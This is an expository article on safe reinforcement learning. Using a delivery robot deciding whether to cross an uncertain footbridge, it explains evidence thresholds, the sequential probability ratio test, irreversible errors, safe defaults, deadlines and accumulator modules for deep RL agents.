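# Evidence accumulation and safe reinforcement learning in an uncertain environment

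## Why an agent waits and what waiting requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Its environment responds to each action, and a number called the reward rates the outcome. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid serious harm. In the strict version of the problem, the agent must avoid serious harm from its first action, while it is still learning. One way to meet this requirement is to wait. The agent keeps to behaviour it has grounds to trust while it collects evidence about a risky action, and takes that action only once the evidence is strong enough.

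The running example is a delivery robot that carries parcels across a river. It can take a long route by road, which it has driven many times, or a short one over an old footbridge that may not hold. The state consists of the robot's position, its load and the condition of the footbridge. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. A delivery over the footbridge earns a reward of 1, and a delivery by road earns 0.6. If the robot falls into the river, it earns no reward for that delivery and can never earn any again.

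The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five items: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A robot that had all five could compute its best policy before moving. Reinforcement learning is used when the transition probabilities are unknown.

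### Learning by making errors

Without those probabilities, the agent has to estimate them by acting. It must choose between exploiting what it knows and exploring actions it knows little about, in case one of them is better. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the best average so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. If ε is 5% and the robot has its two routes to choose from, each delivery has a 2.5% chance of a random trip over the footbridge, and the chance of at least one such trip within 100 deliveries is about 92%. The rule doesn't factor in whether the bridge is likely to hold, so if the bridge is rotten, the robot finds out by falling through.

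An agent in a simulator can try everything without harm because the engineer can reset it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, either because someone resets it periodically or because every state remains reachable from every other. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) points out that in bandit problems, where an action affects only the present reward, the corresponding assumption is a limit on how bad a single reward can be. Under any of these assumptions, trying everything is a sensible plan.

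Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that its laboratory never contained, even if developers do all the training there and release only the finished policy. Developers also write known dangers into the program as prohibitions. This often works in real projects, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that designers will find it harder to anticipate every catastrophe as agents become more autonomous and their surroundings more complex.

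### Two kinds of ignorance

The robot at the footbridge may lack two different pieces of knowledge.

The agent may not know which situation it is in now. The planks are either sound or rotten today, and the camera cannot see inside them. The formal model of such a hidden situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations depend on the state but do not fully reveal it. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) uses this model for a robot that dribbles a football into a goal. The policy acts on the history of observations and actions because the latest observation alone is not enough.

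Evidence about a hidden situation can arrive within a single episode, or one complete run of the task. Suppose half of old footbridges are rotten, and that tapping the deck gives a clear ring on 80% of sound bridges and 20% of rotten ones. One clear ring lowers the probability of rot from 50% to 20%. A second lowers it to about 6%, if the two taps' errors are independent. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* has a similar case, in which a robot faces a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can run tests until only one possibility remains, and then climb down, jump or walk away. When time for testing is limited, choosing the best order of tests is computationally hard.

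The robot may also not know the environment's dynamics, such as how much weight planks of this kind bear in frost or what a clear ring implies about their strength. Reducing this uncertainty usually takes many episodes. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) models the uncertainty by pairing the agent's physical state with a second state that records what the agent has learned so far about the transition rules. An agent that plans well in this enlarged model will tend to earn less reward than one that knew the rules from the start, because it uses some of its actions to learn them.

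Mathematically, uncertainty about the dynamics can be treated as uncertainty about one more hidden fact. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) does this by assuming that one environment is drawn at random at the start of each episode and that the agent isn't told which. In practice it is still useful to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because what the robot learns from tapping today's planks may be useless next month, while what it learns about planks in general applies to every later bridge. The first kind of learning also depends on the second. The calculation with the taps took the figures of 80% and 20% as given, and an agent needs to know how the environment works to get those figures right. If it has them wrong, it can become confident in a false conclusion no matter how many clear rings it hears.

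Both kinds of ignorance differ from chance. A footbridge that the robot understands perfectly might still fail on one crossing in a thousand, and waiting longer will not lower that rate. *SHAPO* (2026) distinguishes this randomness in outcomes from uncertainty about the model, and treats safe exploration as a problem of model uncertainty, where data are scarce.

### Four measures

A *confidence bound* is a limit, computed from data, that contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose n independent trials of an action produced harm in a fraction h of cases. For a number of trials fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

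true rate of harm ≤ h + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) derives an upper bound of this form for a safety constraint on a trained model. The two-sided version, which bounds the true rate from above and below, replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), as in the proof in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

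After 100 crossings of comparable bridges without a collapse, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a 95% upper bound of 12% on the collapse rate. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 15,000 crossings without a collapse. The inequality is loose when the observed rate is zero, and an exact calculation requires only 299 crossings, because a bridge type with a true collapse rate of 1% would survive that many less than 5% of the time. Even 299 crossings is a lot when the agent is trying to avoid crossing.

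*Sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to find a policy of a given quality. Write J for the expected reward of a policy. The sample complexity is then the smallest n for which

P( J(best policy) − J(policy learned from n observations) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall and δ is the acceptable probability of missing the target. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the term for a related count, the number of rounds over an endless run in which the agent's policy falls short by more than ε. They point out that this type of guarantee covers only a fraction 1 − δ of runs, and that in the rest the number of such rounds may be infinite.

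*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, summed over time. If V(s, T) is the highest expected total reward obtainable in T steps from starting state s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent receives, then

Regret(T) = V(s, T) − E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ].

Suppose the footbridge is sound, and count each delivery as one step. A robot that takes the road for 50 deliveries while it gathers evidence, and then switches to the footbridge, has a regret of 50 × 0.4 = 20. A robot that never switches has a regret of 400 after 1,000 deliveries. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The robot that never switches fails this standard because it keeps losing 0.4 on every delivery.

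An agent's reward has to be compared with what the best policy would have earned in the states that policy would have reached. Plaut and colleagues note that some definitions compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent reached. Under such a definition, a robot at the bottom of a river performs perfectly from then on, because no action there would earn more.

An *irreparable error* is one whose damage no later good behaviour can make up for. Let Q(s, a, T) be the highest expected total when the first action is a and every later action is the best available. The loss that the action a locks in is

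Loss(T) = V(s, T) − Q(s, a, T).

For a repairable error, this loss stays below some fixed number however long the run. One needless trip by road, for example, loses the robot 0.4 in total. For an irreparable error, the loss grows in proportion to T. If the bridge is rotten, crossing it loses 0.6 for every delivery the robot would otherwise have made, or 600 over 1,000 deliveries. Liaw and Plaut express the same idea by letting a single reward be arbitrarily negative.

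In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance of avoiding it. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

### Somewhere safe to wait

Waiting is an action, and it can do harm because the environment keeps changing while an agent gathers evidence. A robot that halts in front of a footbridge is probably safe, but one that halts on a level crossing is in danger of being hit by a train. An agent that waits therefore needs a safe default, which is something it can do in the meantime that is safe whatever the answer to the question it is trying to settle.

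The simplest default is to do nothing, which works when the agent's options stay open while it gathers evidence, as they do for the robot tapping the deck. When the agent must act, the default is a known policy, such as taking the road. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one policy whose expected harm stays below the permitted limit, by a margin, under every version of the dynamics that the agent's prior knowledge allows. This is demanding, because a policy that is safe only under the most likely version does not qualify.

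When cases arrive one after another, the agent can abstain by skipping the current case and waiting for the next. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent that abstains always receives a reward of exactly zero and learns nothing about what reward acting would have brought. The remaining default is to hand over to a mentor, a person or system the agent can ask what to do. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent does this whenever the reward it predicts for its own plan drops below a fixed threshold. The mentor only needs to know one safe action in the current situation, rather than recognise every dangerous one. Unlike abstaining, handing over also gives the agent evidence, because it sees what the mentor did.

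### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

A safe default and unlimited patience are not enough, as Plaut and colleagues show with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

If two worlds differ only in that the actions have swapped places, everything the agent observes before trying one of them has the same distribution in both worlds. Whatever rule it follows, it therefore picks the left-hand action first with the same probability, q, in each. The probability of disaster is then q in one world and 1 − q in the other, so it is at least a half in one of them. Waiting a thousand steps doesn't help, because observations that are equally likely in both worlds cannot distinguish them. A safe default worth 0.6 per step, compared with 1 for Heaven and 0 for Hell, lets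 the agent avoid ruin, but staying with it gives up 0.4 per step for as long as the agent runs. Its regret grows in proportion to time whether it tries an action or stays with the default.

A Bayesian agent, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them, could compute the better bet instead of waiting, but the answer depends on its prior. With even odds, the calculation favors neither action, and with odds of nine to one, the agent does well only to the extent that the odds were right. Ebtekar and Cohen make this point about AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a Bayesian agent, which avoids traps or steers into them depending on its prior. More generally, Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge ill-posed, since nothing could then certify any policy as safe.

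Tapping the footbridge worked because the robot already knew how the sound relates to the state of the wood. Waiting can help only if there is some such link between the untried action and what the agent knows. The literature contains four main candidates for this link.

- *Similar cases.* Suppose the reward of an action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations. If crossing earned 1 on a bridge at distance d from this one, it will earn at least 1 − L·d here. The guarantee fades with distance, and it presupposes a measure of distance that tracks what matters. Two bridges with the same coat of paint may look very close.
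- *Recorded data.* Other robots, or people, may have crossed already. Their logs can replace the agent's own trials, provided that they include the action in question under comparable conditions.
- *A prior model.* An engineer's load calculation or a simulator can predict the result of an action that nobody has taken. Vignola and colleagues require a known limit on how far such a model may be from the truth. Rough knowledge is sometimes plenty: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers.
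- *A mentor.* The mentor brings knowledge that the agent lacks, and Ebtekar and Cohen hold that in fully general environments some outside guidance of this kind is unavoidable. It costs the mentor's time, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor.

An agent that had only a mentor would have to ask every time, because it could not tell which new cases the mentor's earlier answers cover. Judging how similar a new case is to earlier ones lets it tell. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with both a mentor and this ability can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often.

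Anyone building such an agent needs the safe default and the link first, because no later step can make up for the lack of either. If the dynamics are known and only the present situation is hidden, the builder then has to set the evidence threshold at which the agent stops waiting and acts. If the dynamics are also unknown, the agent has to learn when to wait, and the learned policy needs to be checked against recorded data before it controls anything. After that, the agent can collect new data, starting with behaviour already certified as safe by the evidence and gradually expanding from there. If an action might do irreparable damage and no such evidence covers it, the agent should avoid it or consult a mentor.

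## Setting the evidence threshold for a single decision

Suppose the robot at the footbridge has the right figures for its taps, which ring clear 80% of the time on a sound bridge and 20% of the time on a rotten one. Suppose also that each tap is independent of the others. The robot only has to decide when to stop tapping. Crossing a rotten bridge is a false permission, and turning back from a sound one is a false refusal. Let α be the probability that the robot crosses when the bridge is rotten, and β the probability that it turns back when the bridge is sound. More taps can lower both probabilities, but every tap takes time.

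The robot could fix the number of taps in advance, count the clear rings and then decide. This wastes taps on easy cases, because after eight clear rings in a row, another ten taps add little information. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), a rule for deciding after each reading whether to take another.

### Two boundaries on the likelihood ratio

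After each tap, the robot computes the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted what it has heard:

Λ = P(readings so far | sound) / P(readings so far | rotten).

A clear ring multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a dull thud multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. After c clear rings and d dull thuds, Λ is 4^(c − d). Only the difference c − d matters, so five clear rings and no thuds give the same Λ as 25 clear rings and 20 thuds.

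The builder picks two boundaries, A below 1 and B above 1. The robot crosses as soon as Λ reaches B, turns back as soon as Λ falls to A, and taps again while Λ is between them.

These boundaries limit the two error rates for a simple reason. Take any sequence of readings that ends with the robot crossing. Since Λ has reached B, that sequence is at least B times as probable on a sound bridge as on a rotten one. Now add up the probabilities of all such sequences. On a sound bridge they sum to 1 − β, the chance of crossing, and on a rotten bridge they sum to α. So 1 − β ≥ Bα, and the same argument applied to the sequences that end in turning back gives the other half:

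α ≤ (1 − β)/B ≤ 1/B and β ≤ A(1 − α) ≤ A.

The sums equal these probabilities only if the robot is certain to stop eventually. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove that it is. Any long enough block of readings has some fixed chance of moving Λ across the whole gap between the boundaries, so the chance that the robot is still tapping after n readings shrinks geometrically with n.

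The argument covers sequences of every length, which is why the robot may check its evidence after every tap. Hoeffding's inequality gives no such freedom. A robot that recomputed that bound after each trial and stopped the first time it looked good enough would make more errors than the stated δ. (Confidence sequences, which come up again with recorded data, repair this for estimated quantities.)

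### The robot's test in numbers

To choose the boundaries, the builder treats the inequalities as equations and solves for A and B:

B ≈ (1 − β)/α and A ≈ β/(1 − α).

If the builder will accept a 0.1% chance of false permission and a 1% chance of false refusal, B is 990 and A is about 0.01. The smallest power of 4 above B is 4⁵ = 1,024, and the largest power of 4 below A is 4⁻⁴, or about 0.004. The robot should therefore cross at a net lead of five clear rings and turn back at a net lead of four dull thuds.

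Because Λ moves only by factors of 4, it lands exactly on a boundary and never jumps past it. The inequalities then hold as equations, and solving them gives

α = (1 − A)/(B − A) and β = A(B − 1)/(B − A).

With B = 1,024 and A = 1/256, the robot crosses a rotten bridge about 0.1% of the time and turns back from a sound one about 0.4% of the time.

The average number of taps can be calculated with Wald's identity: the average final lead equals the average number of taps times the average change in lead per tap. On a sound bridge, the lead rises by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per tap. It ends at +5 in 99.6% of runs and at −4 in the rest, for an average of 4.96, so the robot needs 4.96/0.6 = 8.3 taps on average. On a rotten bridge, it needs an average of 6.7.

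A test with a fixed number of taps needs 18 to keep the errors to 0.1% and 1%. The robot would cross if at least 10 of the 18 rang clear. With 17 taps, no cut-off meets both limits. The sequential test takes less than half as many taps on average, but about one run in forty on a sound bridge needs more than 18.

Most sensors give readings of varying strength, so Λ usually overshoots the boundary. *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann* (Lehmann, 2012) gives an example in which an event happens either 5% or 17% of the time and the target error rates are 5% and 10%. The approximate boundaries give actual error rates of 3.1% and 9.9%, and the test takes about 31 readings on average under one hypothesis and 30 under the other. Boundaries tuned by trial and error reduce those averages to 30.5 and 26.1, while a fixed-size test needs 57. Only the last reading causes the overshoot, so it can't build up,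 and its main effect is to make the error rates somewhat lower than the builder asked for.

The sequential test saves a larger share of the fixed-size test's time as the error limits tighten. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) gives formulas for the case where evidence arrives continuously and both errors have the same limit. They imply that the sequential test takes, on average, 49% of the fixed-size test's time when the limit is 5%, 42% when it is 1% and 36% when it is 0.1%. The percentage approaches 25% as the limit goes to zero.

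### Why no other test needs fewer readings

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test, sequential or not, needs fewer readings on average than the SPRT if both its error probabilities are no larger. This holds whether the bridge is sound or rotten, so such a test cannot save taps on sound bridges by taking more on rotten ones.

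For the robot's two-valued readings, the proof is short. Let D be the average rise of ln Λ per tap on a sound bridge, which is 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83. By Wald's identity, the average of ln Λ at the end is D times the average number of taps. For any test with error rates α and β, that final average can't be lower than a quantity that depends on α and β alone, and so

E[taps | sound] ≥ [ (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)) ] / D.

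The two sides are equal when Λ always ends at one of exactly two values, as it does for the robot. With the robot's error rates, the bound for a sound bridge is 8.3 taps, so no test with error rates as low can average fewer. The corresponding bound for a rotten bridge is 6.7 taps. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that, in general, the gap between this bound and the SPRT's performance measures how much the overshoot varies. When the overshoot doesn't vary, the bound alone is enough to prove Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem.

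When the overshoot varies, the proof has to weigh errors against readings. Lehmann assigns a penalty to each kind of error and to each reading, and a prior probability to each hypothesis, then looks for the rule with the lowest expected total penalty. The best rule is to keep taking readings while the probability that the bridge is sound lies between two numbers. These numbers stay fixed because the penalties for past taps can't be undone and the supply of future taps doesn't shrink, so only the robot's belief changes. Every SPRT is the best rule for some set of penalties. A test with equal or smaller errors and fewer readings would have a lower expected total under those penalties, so it can't exist.

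Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, prove the result in elementary steps for readings like the robot's. They draw a grid with the number of clear readings along one side and the number of dull ones along the other. Any stopping rule then labels each square "cross", "turn back" or "continue". They start with an arbitrary labelling and change a few squares at a time until two parallel lines separate the three labels, which gives the net-lead rule. No change raises the combined penalty for errors and readings by more than a negligible amount.

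The theorem requires that the readings be independent and all follow the same distribution, which may not be true of two taps on the same plank. It also requires exactly two hypotheses, one of which is true, and each must give exact probabilities for the readings.

The bridge may fit neither hypothesis. If it is cracked and rings clear on half of all taps, the net lead doesn't drift in either direction. The robot then takes 20 taps on average, more than the fixed-size test, and crosses four times out of nine. The 0.1% limit on false permission gives no protection here, because it applies only to rotten bridges. Lehmann gives a similar example, with hypotheses of 40% and 60% and error limits of 0.5%. If the true rate is 50%, the SPRT averages 170 readings, while the fixed-size test takes 160.

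### More than two possibilities

The obvious fix is to add "cracked" as a third hypothesis. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes the standard extension, the matrix SPRT, which the statistician Gary Lorden analysed. The agent computes a likelihood ratio for every pair of hypotheses. It accepts a hypothesis once its likelihood ratio against each of the others reaches the boundary set for that pair. If the boundary for accepting "sound" over "cracked" is B, the chance of accepting "sound" on a cracked bridge is at most 1/B, by the same summing of probabilities as before.

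With a separate boundary for each pair, the builder can be strict only where an error is dangerous. A robot that mistakes a cracked bridge for a sound one could fall into the water, so that boundary might be 1,000. The boundary can be low for mistaking a cracked bridge for a rotten one, which does no harm because the robot takes the road either way.

With three or more hypotheses, the matrix SPRT is no longer exactly optimal. But Lorden proved that as the permitted error rates go to zero, the gap between its average number of readings and the smallest possible average also goes to zero.

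The number of readings depends mainly on the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out. For small error limits, it is roughly ln(1/error) divided by the average rise in the log-likelihood ratio per reading. *Sequential multiple testing with multiple hypotheses and prior information* (2026) proves that this kind of formula still holds when the agent tests several data streams at once. On a sound bridge, the log-ratio against "rotten" rises by an average of 0.83 per tap. Against "cracked" it rises by only 0.19, because a clear ring multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.6 and a thud by 0.4. With each error limited to 0.1%, the agent needs about 8 taps to rule out rot and about 36 to rule out cracks. If the test leaves out the "cracked" hypothesis, it finishes much sooner, but the agent then crosses nearly half of all cracked bridges.

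### From error rates to costs

The error rate α is the chance that the robot crosses if the bridge is rotten. The chance that a bridge is rotten once the robot has decided to cross it also depends on how common rot is. If half of old bridges are rotten, a net lead of five clear rings leaves a 0.1% probability of rot. If 99% are rotten, the same lead leaves an 8.8% probability. Some versions of the multi-hypothesis test, such as the one in *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009), account for the prior by stopping when the updated probability of one hypothesis is high enough.

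Even with the right prior, an error rate of 0.1% may be too high. With 1,000 deliveries ahead, the robot gains 0.4 by crossing a sound bridge and loses 600 by crossing a rotten one. One crossing is worth the risk only if the probability of rot is below 0.4/600.4, or 0.067%. Starting from even odds, the robot needs at least six net clear rings, which bring the probability down to 0.024%. With 10,000 deliveries ahead, it needs seven.

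A full calculation also includes the penalty for taking each reading. The standard example is the tiger problem, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses to illustrate planning with a hidden state. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward, with even odds for each arrangement. Opening the right door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

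Suppose the agent faces this choice once, does not discount later rewards, and opens a door when one side has a net lead of n. Each step of the lead multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67, so the probability of opening the wrong door is e = 1/(1 + 5.67ⁿ). The lead moves by 0.7 per listen on average towards the tiger's true side, so by Wald's identity the agent listens n(1 − 2e)/0.7 times. The value of the plan is

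V(n) = 10(1 − e) − 100e − n(1 − 2e)/0.7.

| Net lead | Chance of wrong door | Average listens | Value if the tiger costs 100 | Value if the tiger costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.0 | −7.5 | −142.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | −23.2 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

With a penalty of 100, the agent does best at a lead of 3. A lead of 4 prevents some further errors, but errors are already so rare at a lead of 3 that preventing more of them doesn't make up for the extra listening. When the penalty is ten times as large, the best lead rises only to 4.

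### Why the threshold grows with the logarithm of the harm

Each extra step of lead costs about the same amount of listening but divides the remaining risk by 5.67. A tenfold increase in harm is therefore cancelled by fewer than two extra steps. To see this in general, let L be the loss from an error, c the cost of a reading, k the factor by which one step of lead multiplies the odds, and m the average change in the lead per reading. Ignoring small terms, the agent wants the n that minimises

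L·k⁻ⁿ + c·n/m.

Setting the derivative to zero gives kⁿ = L·m·ln k / c. The left-hand side is the boundary on the likelihood ratio, so it grows in proportion to the harm, and the number of readings grows with the logarithm of the harm. For the tiger problem, the formula gives a lead of 2.8 at a penalty of 100 and 4.1 at 1,000, which round to the leads in the table. Each tenfold increase in the penalty adds 1.3 to the lead, or about two listens.

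Bartroff and Tartakovsky give the corresponding result for any finite number of hypotheses. When the penalty for taking a reading is small compared with the loss from an error, the best boundary for each pair of hypotheses is the prior odds against the one being accepted, multiplied by the loss from accepting it wrongly and divided by the penalty per reading, with a correction for overshoot.

A builder can therefore set a good threshold from a rough estimate of the harm. In the tiger problem, a lead of 3 is best for any penalty between about 53 and 316, and a lead of 4 is best from there up to about 1,790. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that in symmetric problems, one lead is always best over a range of penalties. The same logarithm makes it important to know the sensor's accuracy, though. If the sensor is worse than the builder thinks, each step of lead removes less risk than calculated,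 and the shortfall compounds with every step.

When a mistake would do more harm, taking a safe default can be better than raising the threshold. At a penalty of 100,000, the best plan waits for a lead of 7 and is worth about −0.5. Kaelbling and colleagues' agent has no way to leave, but an agent with a safe default worth 0 should take it without listening. Poor readings have the same effect at the ordinary penalty of 100. If listening is only 65% accurate, the best plan for a single decision waits for a lead of 4 and still loses 9.8 on average. A builder should therefore check that the best threshold beats the default before setting one.

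In the main version of the tiger problem, the task repeats, with a new tiger placed at random behind one of the two doors each time the agent opens one, and the agent discounts later rewards. The best policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found is to open a door at a lead of 2, one less than for a single decision, because listening now also delays the next chance of a reward. An agent that waits for a lead of 2 earns about 1.08 per step, counting the step on which it opens the door, compared with 0.98 for one that waits for a lead of 3. When listening is only 65% accurate, the best lead in the repeated version is 5.

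The agent that opens a door at a lead of 2 meets the tiger in 3% of its decisions. This is acceptable only because, in the model, the agent receives a penalty of 100 and continues. If the tiger ended the run, the penalty would have to include all the reward the agent could have earned afterwards, as it did for the robot in the river.

### Deadlines

The threshold has stayed constant so far because the agent could always take another reading for the same penalty, which is no longer true when there is a deadline. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, study an agent that loses 1 for a wrong answer, c for each step of delay and d for missing the deadline. The agent knows the probability distribution of the deadline but not the exact time.

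The best rule is provably to answer when the agent's belief reaches one of two thresholds, which either stay constant or move towards each other over time. The proof compares the expected loss from continuing now with the expected loss from continuing one step later, from the same belief. The later loss is higher by at least c, because the extra step adds a penalty of c and the closer deadline can only increase the loss. So if continuing is not worthwhile at some belief now, it won't be worthwhile at that belief later. If the deadline is certain to come by some known time, the agent should answer just before that time at the latest, whatever it believes.

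The theorem requires that the chance of the deadline arriving at the next step, given that it hasn't arrived yet, never decreases over time. Fixed deadlines satisfy this condition, as do many familiar random ones. A deadline that comes either very early or very late does not, because once the early period has passed, the deadline is unlikely to arrive soon. If the chance of being cut off is the same at every step, the threshold is lower than it would be without a deadline but stays constant. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting can be interpreted in the same way, with a discount factor γ equivalent to a probability 1 − γ that the run ends at each step.

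Frazier and Yu simulated decisions with weak evidence, where each reading was positive 45% of the time under one hypothesis and 55% under the other. Deadlines averaged between 25 and 40 steps. The thresholds narrowed smoothly as the deadline approached. They narrowed earlier when the deadline's timing was less certain, because the agent then risked being cut off sooner. They also narrowed earlier when the penalty d was higher, by an amount roughly proportional to the logarithm of d.

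For a safe agent, Frazier and Yu's most important assumption is that d, the penalty for missing the deadline, is at least 0.5, so missing the deadline is never better than guessing. This is true for an agent without a safe default, which is right to act on weaker and weaker evidence as time runs out. Frazier and Yu note that if d is lower, the agent may prefer to run out of time, and the range of beliefs at which it waits may grow instead of shrinking.

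The tiger problem shows how much a default matters. Suppose the agent makes one decision, with a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, a limited number of listens and the option of walking away for 0. While it has at least one listen left, it should open a door only at a lead of 3. When it has none left, it should open at a lead of 2, which is worth 6.7 on average, but walk away at a lead of 1, where opening is worth −6.5. If it couldn't walk away, it would have to open a door even at a lead of 1, and with no lead it would have to guess, which is worth −45 on average. Deadline pressure can thus remove the part of the threshold that came from the value of further readings, but with a safe default available, it can't push the threshold below the point at which acting is worth the risk.

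A builder may also set a fixed limit on the rate of false permissions instead of trading safety for speed. The deadline then has almost the opposite effect. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests that must keep their rate of false alarms below a set limit, whenever they stop, when a detection after the deadline has no value. For the robot, a false alarm is a decision to cross a rotten bridge. The test most likely to reach a decision in time uses nearly all the evidence before deciding, and in one standard case, estimating the mean of normally distributed readings, it can never decide before the deadline. Under a fixed safety limit, time pressure therefore leads to missed crossings rather than extra accidents.

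### Danger while waiting

Danger while waiting adds to the penalty for each reading. Suppose every listen in the tiger problem carries a 1% chance of a separate injury with a penalty of 100, after which the agent can continue. The average penalty per listen rises from 1 to 2. Waiting for a lead of 2 now gives an average return of 1.3, compared with 0.9 for a lead of 3, so the best threshold falls from 3 to 2. This new threshold stays constant if the danger does, but falls over time if the danger increases, as it would for a robot deliberating on a riverbank during a flood. The robot would need less and less evidence to cross or to turn back, so it would decide sooner either way.

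The reward can also disappear at a random time while the agent waits. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) analyses this case for an agent that is testing whether the reward is worth having. The best rule is again to act when the agent's belief first reaches a boundary.

Sometimes the danger depends on the hidden situation. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) points out that earlier models of random deadlines assumed it did not. *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022) includes a test in which the agent has unlimited time under one hypothesis but can be interrupted at a constant rate under the other. Each moment without an interruption is then evidence for the hypothesis with unlimited time.

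A robot that taps while standing on the bridge is in a similar position. Suppose a rotten bridge has a 1% chance of giving way under it each minute and a sound one never gives way. Ten minutes without a collapse then multiply the odds that the bridge is sound by about 1.1, while a single clear ring from a tap multiplies them by 4. If the bridge is rotten, the robot runs a risk of nearly 10% over those ten minutes, and surviving them provides only a small fraction of the evidence it would get from one tap. It should therefore tap from the bank.

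The threshold can also change without a deadline or danger if the agent is unsure how its readings arise. In *Bayesian Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing in Discrete Time*, Ekström and Wang consider readings governed by an unknown number, where the agent only needs to decide which of two ranges contains that number. The agent's estimate becomes more concentrated as readings accumulate, so later readings change the estimate less. For a large class of such problems, the best boundaries move in only one direction over time.

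A threshold that varies with time rarely has a short formula. Frazier and Yu calculated theirs by working backwards from a final time, using a table with about a thousand possible beliefs at each of 60 steps. Such a table is manageable for one hidden fact with two possible values, but it quickly becomes too large when there are many hidden facts. The agent also can't fill it in without knowing the probabilities of its readings. For these reasons, some builders train a neural network to learn the threshold from experience.

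## Training an agent to wait

Deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to choose their actions, normally have to pick an action at every step. A designer can add "do nothing" to the list, but the network then has to pick it repeatedly while evidence comes in, and choosing another action even once ends the wait. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018) built an agent that does nothing unless the evidence for one action passes a threshold. It does this through an accumulator module, which brought evidence accumulation into deep reinforcement learning as a separate part of the network. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, had already trained networks that learned to accumulate evidence without such a module.

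### How the accumulator module works

The module replaces the last layer of the network and has one channel for each action. At every step it does the following:

1. It converts the observation o into an evidence vector κ = f(o), with one number for each action.
2. It adds this vector to a running sum ν, which starts at zero in each episode.
3. It turns the sums into preferences that add up to 1, using the softmax function ρᵢ = exp(νᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(νⱼ).
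4. It takes action i if ρᵢ exceeds the threshold τ. Otherwise it does nothing until the next observation.

The softmax depends only on the differences between the sums. If two actions have equally strong evidence, neither preference can exceed a half, so an agent with a threshold above a half keeps waiting. For the robot at the footbridge, a clear ring would add evidence to the "cross" channel and a dull thud to the "turn back" channel. If each tap adds ln 4, the module carries out the sequential probability ratio test, and a net lead of five clear rings gives a preference of 99.9% for crossing. Unlike in the classical test, the agent can learn both the evidence function f and the threshold τ from reward.

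Agarwal and colleagues based the module's design on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In their account, a direct pathway promotes an action, an indirect pathway holds it back, and a third, hyperdirect pathway can halt all actions. Dunovan and Verstynen (2016), in *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, argue that the competition between the direct and indirect pathways reflects how uncertain the animal is about an action. In the module, the softmax takes the place of this competition. The module has no working counterpart to the hyperdirect pathway, which Agarwal and colleagues left for later work.

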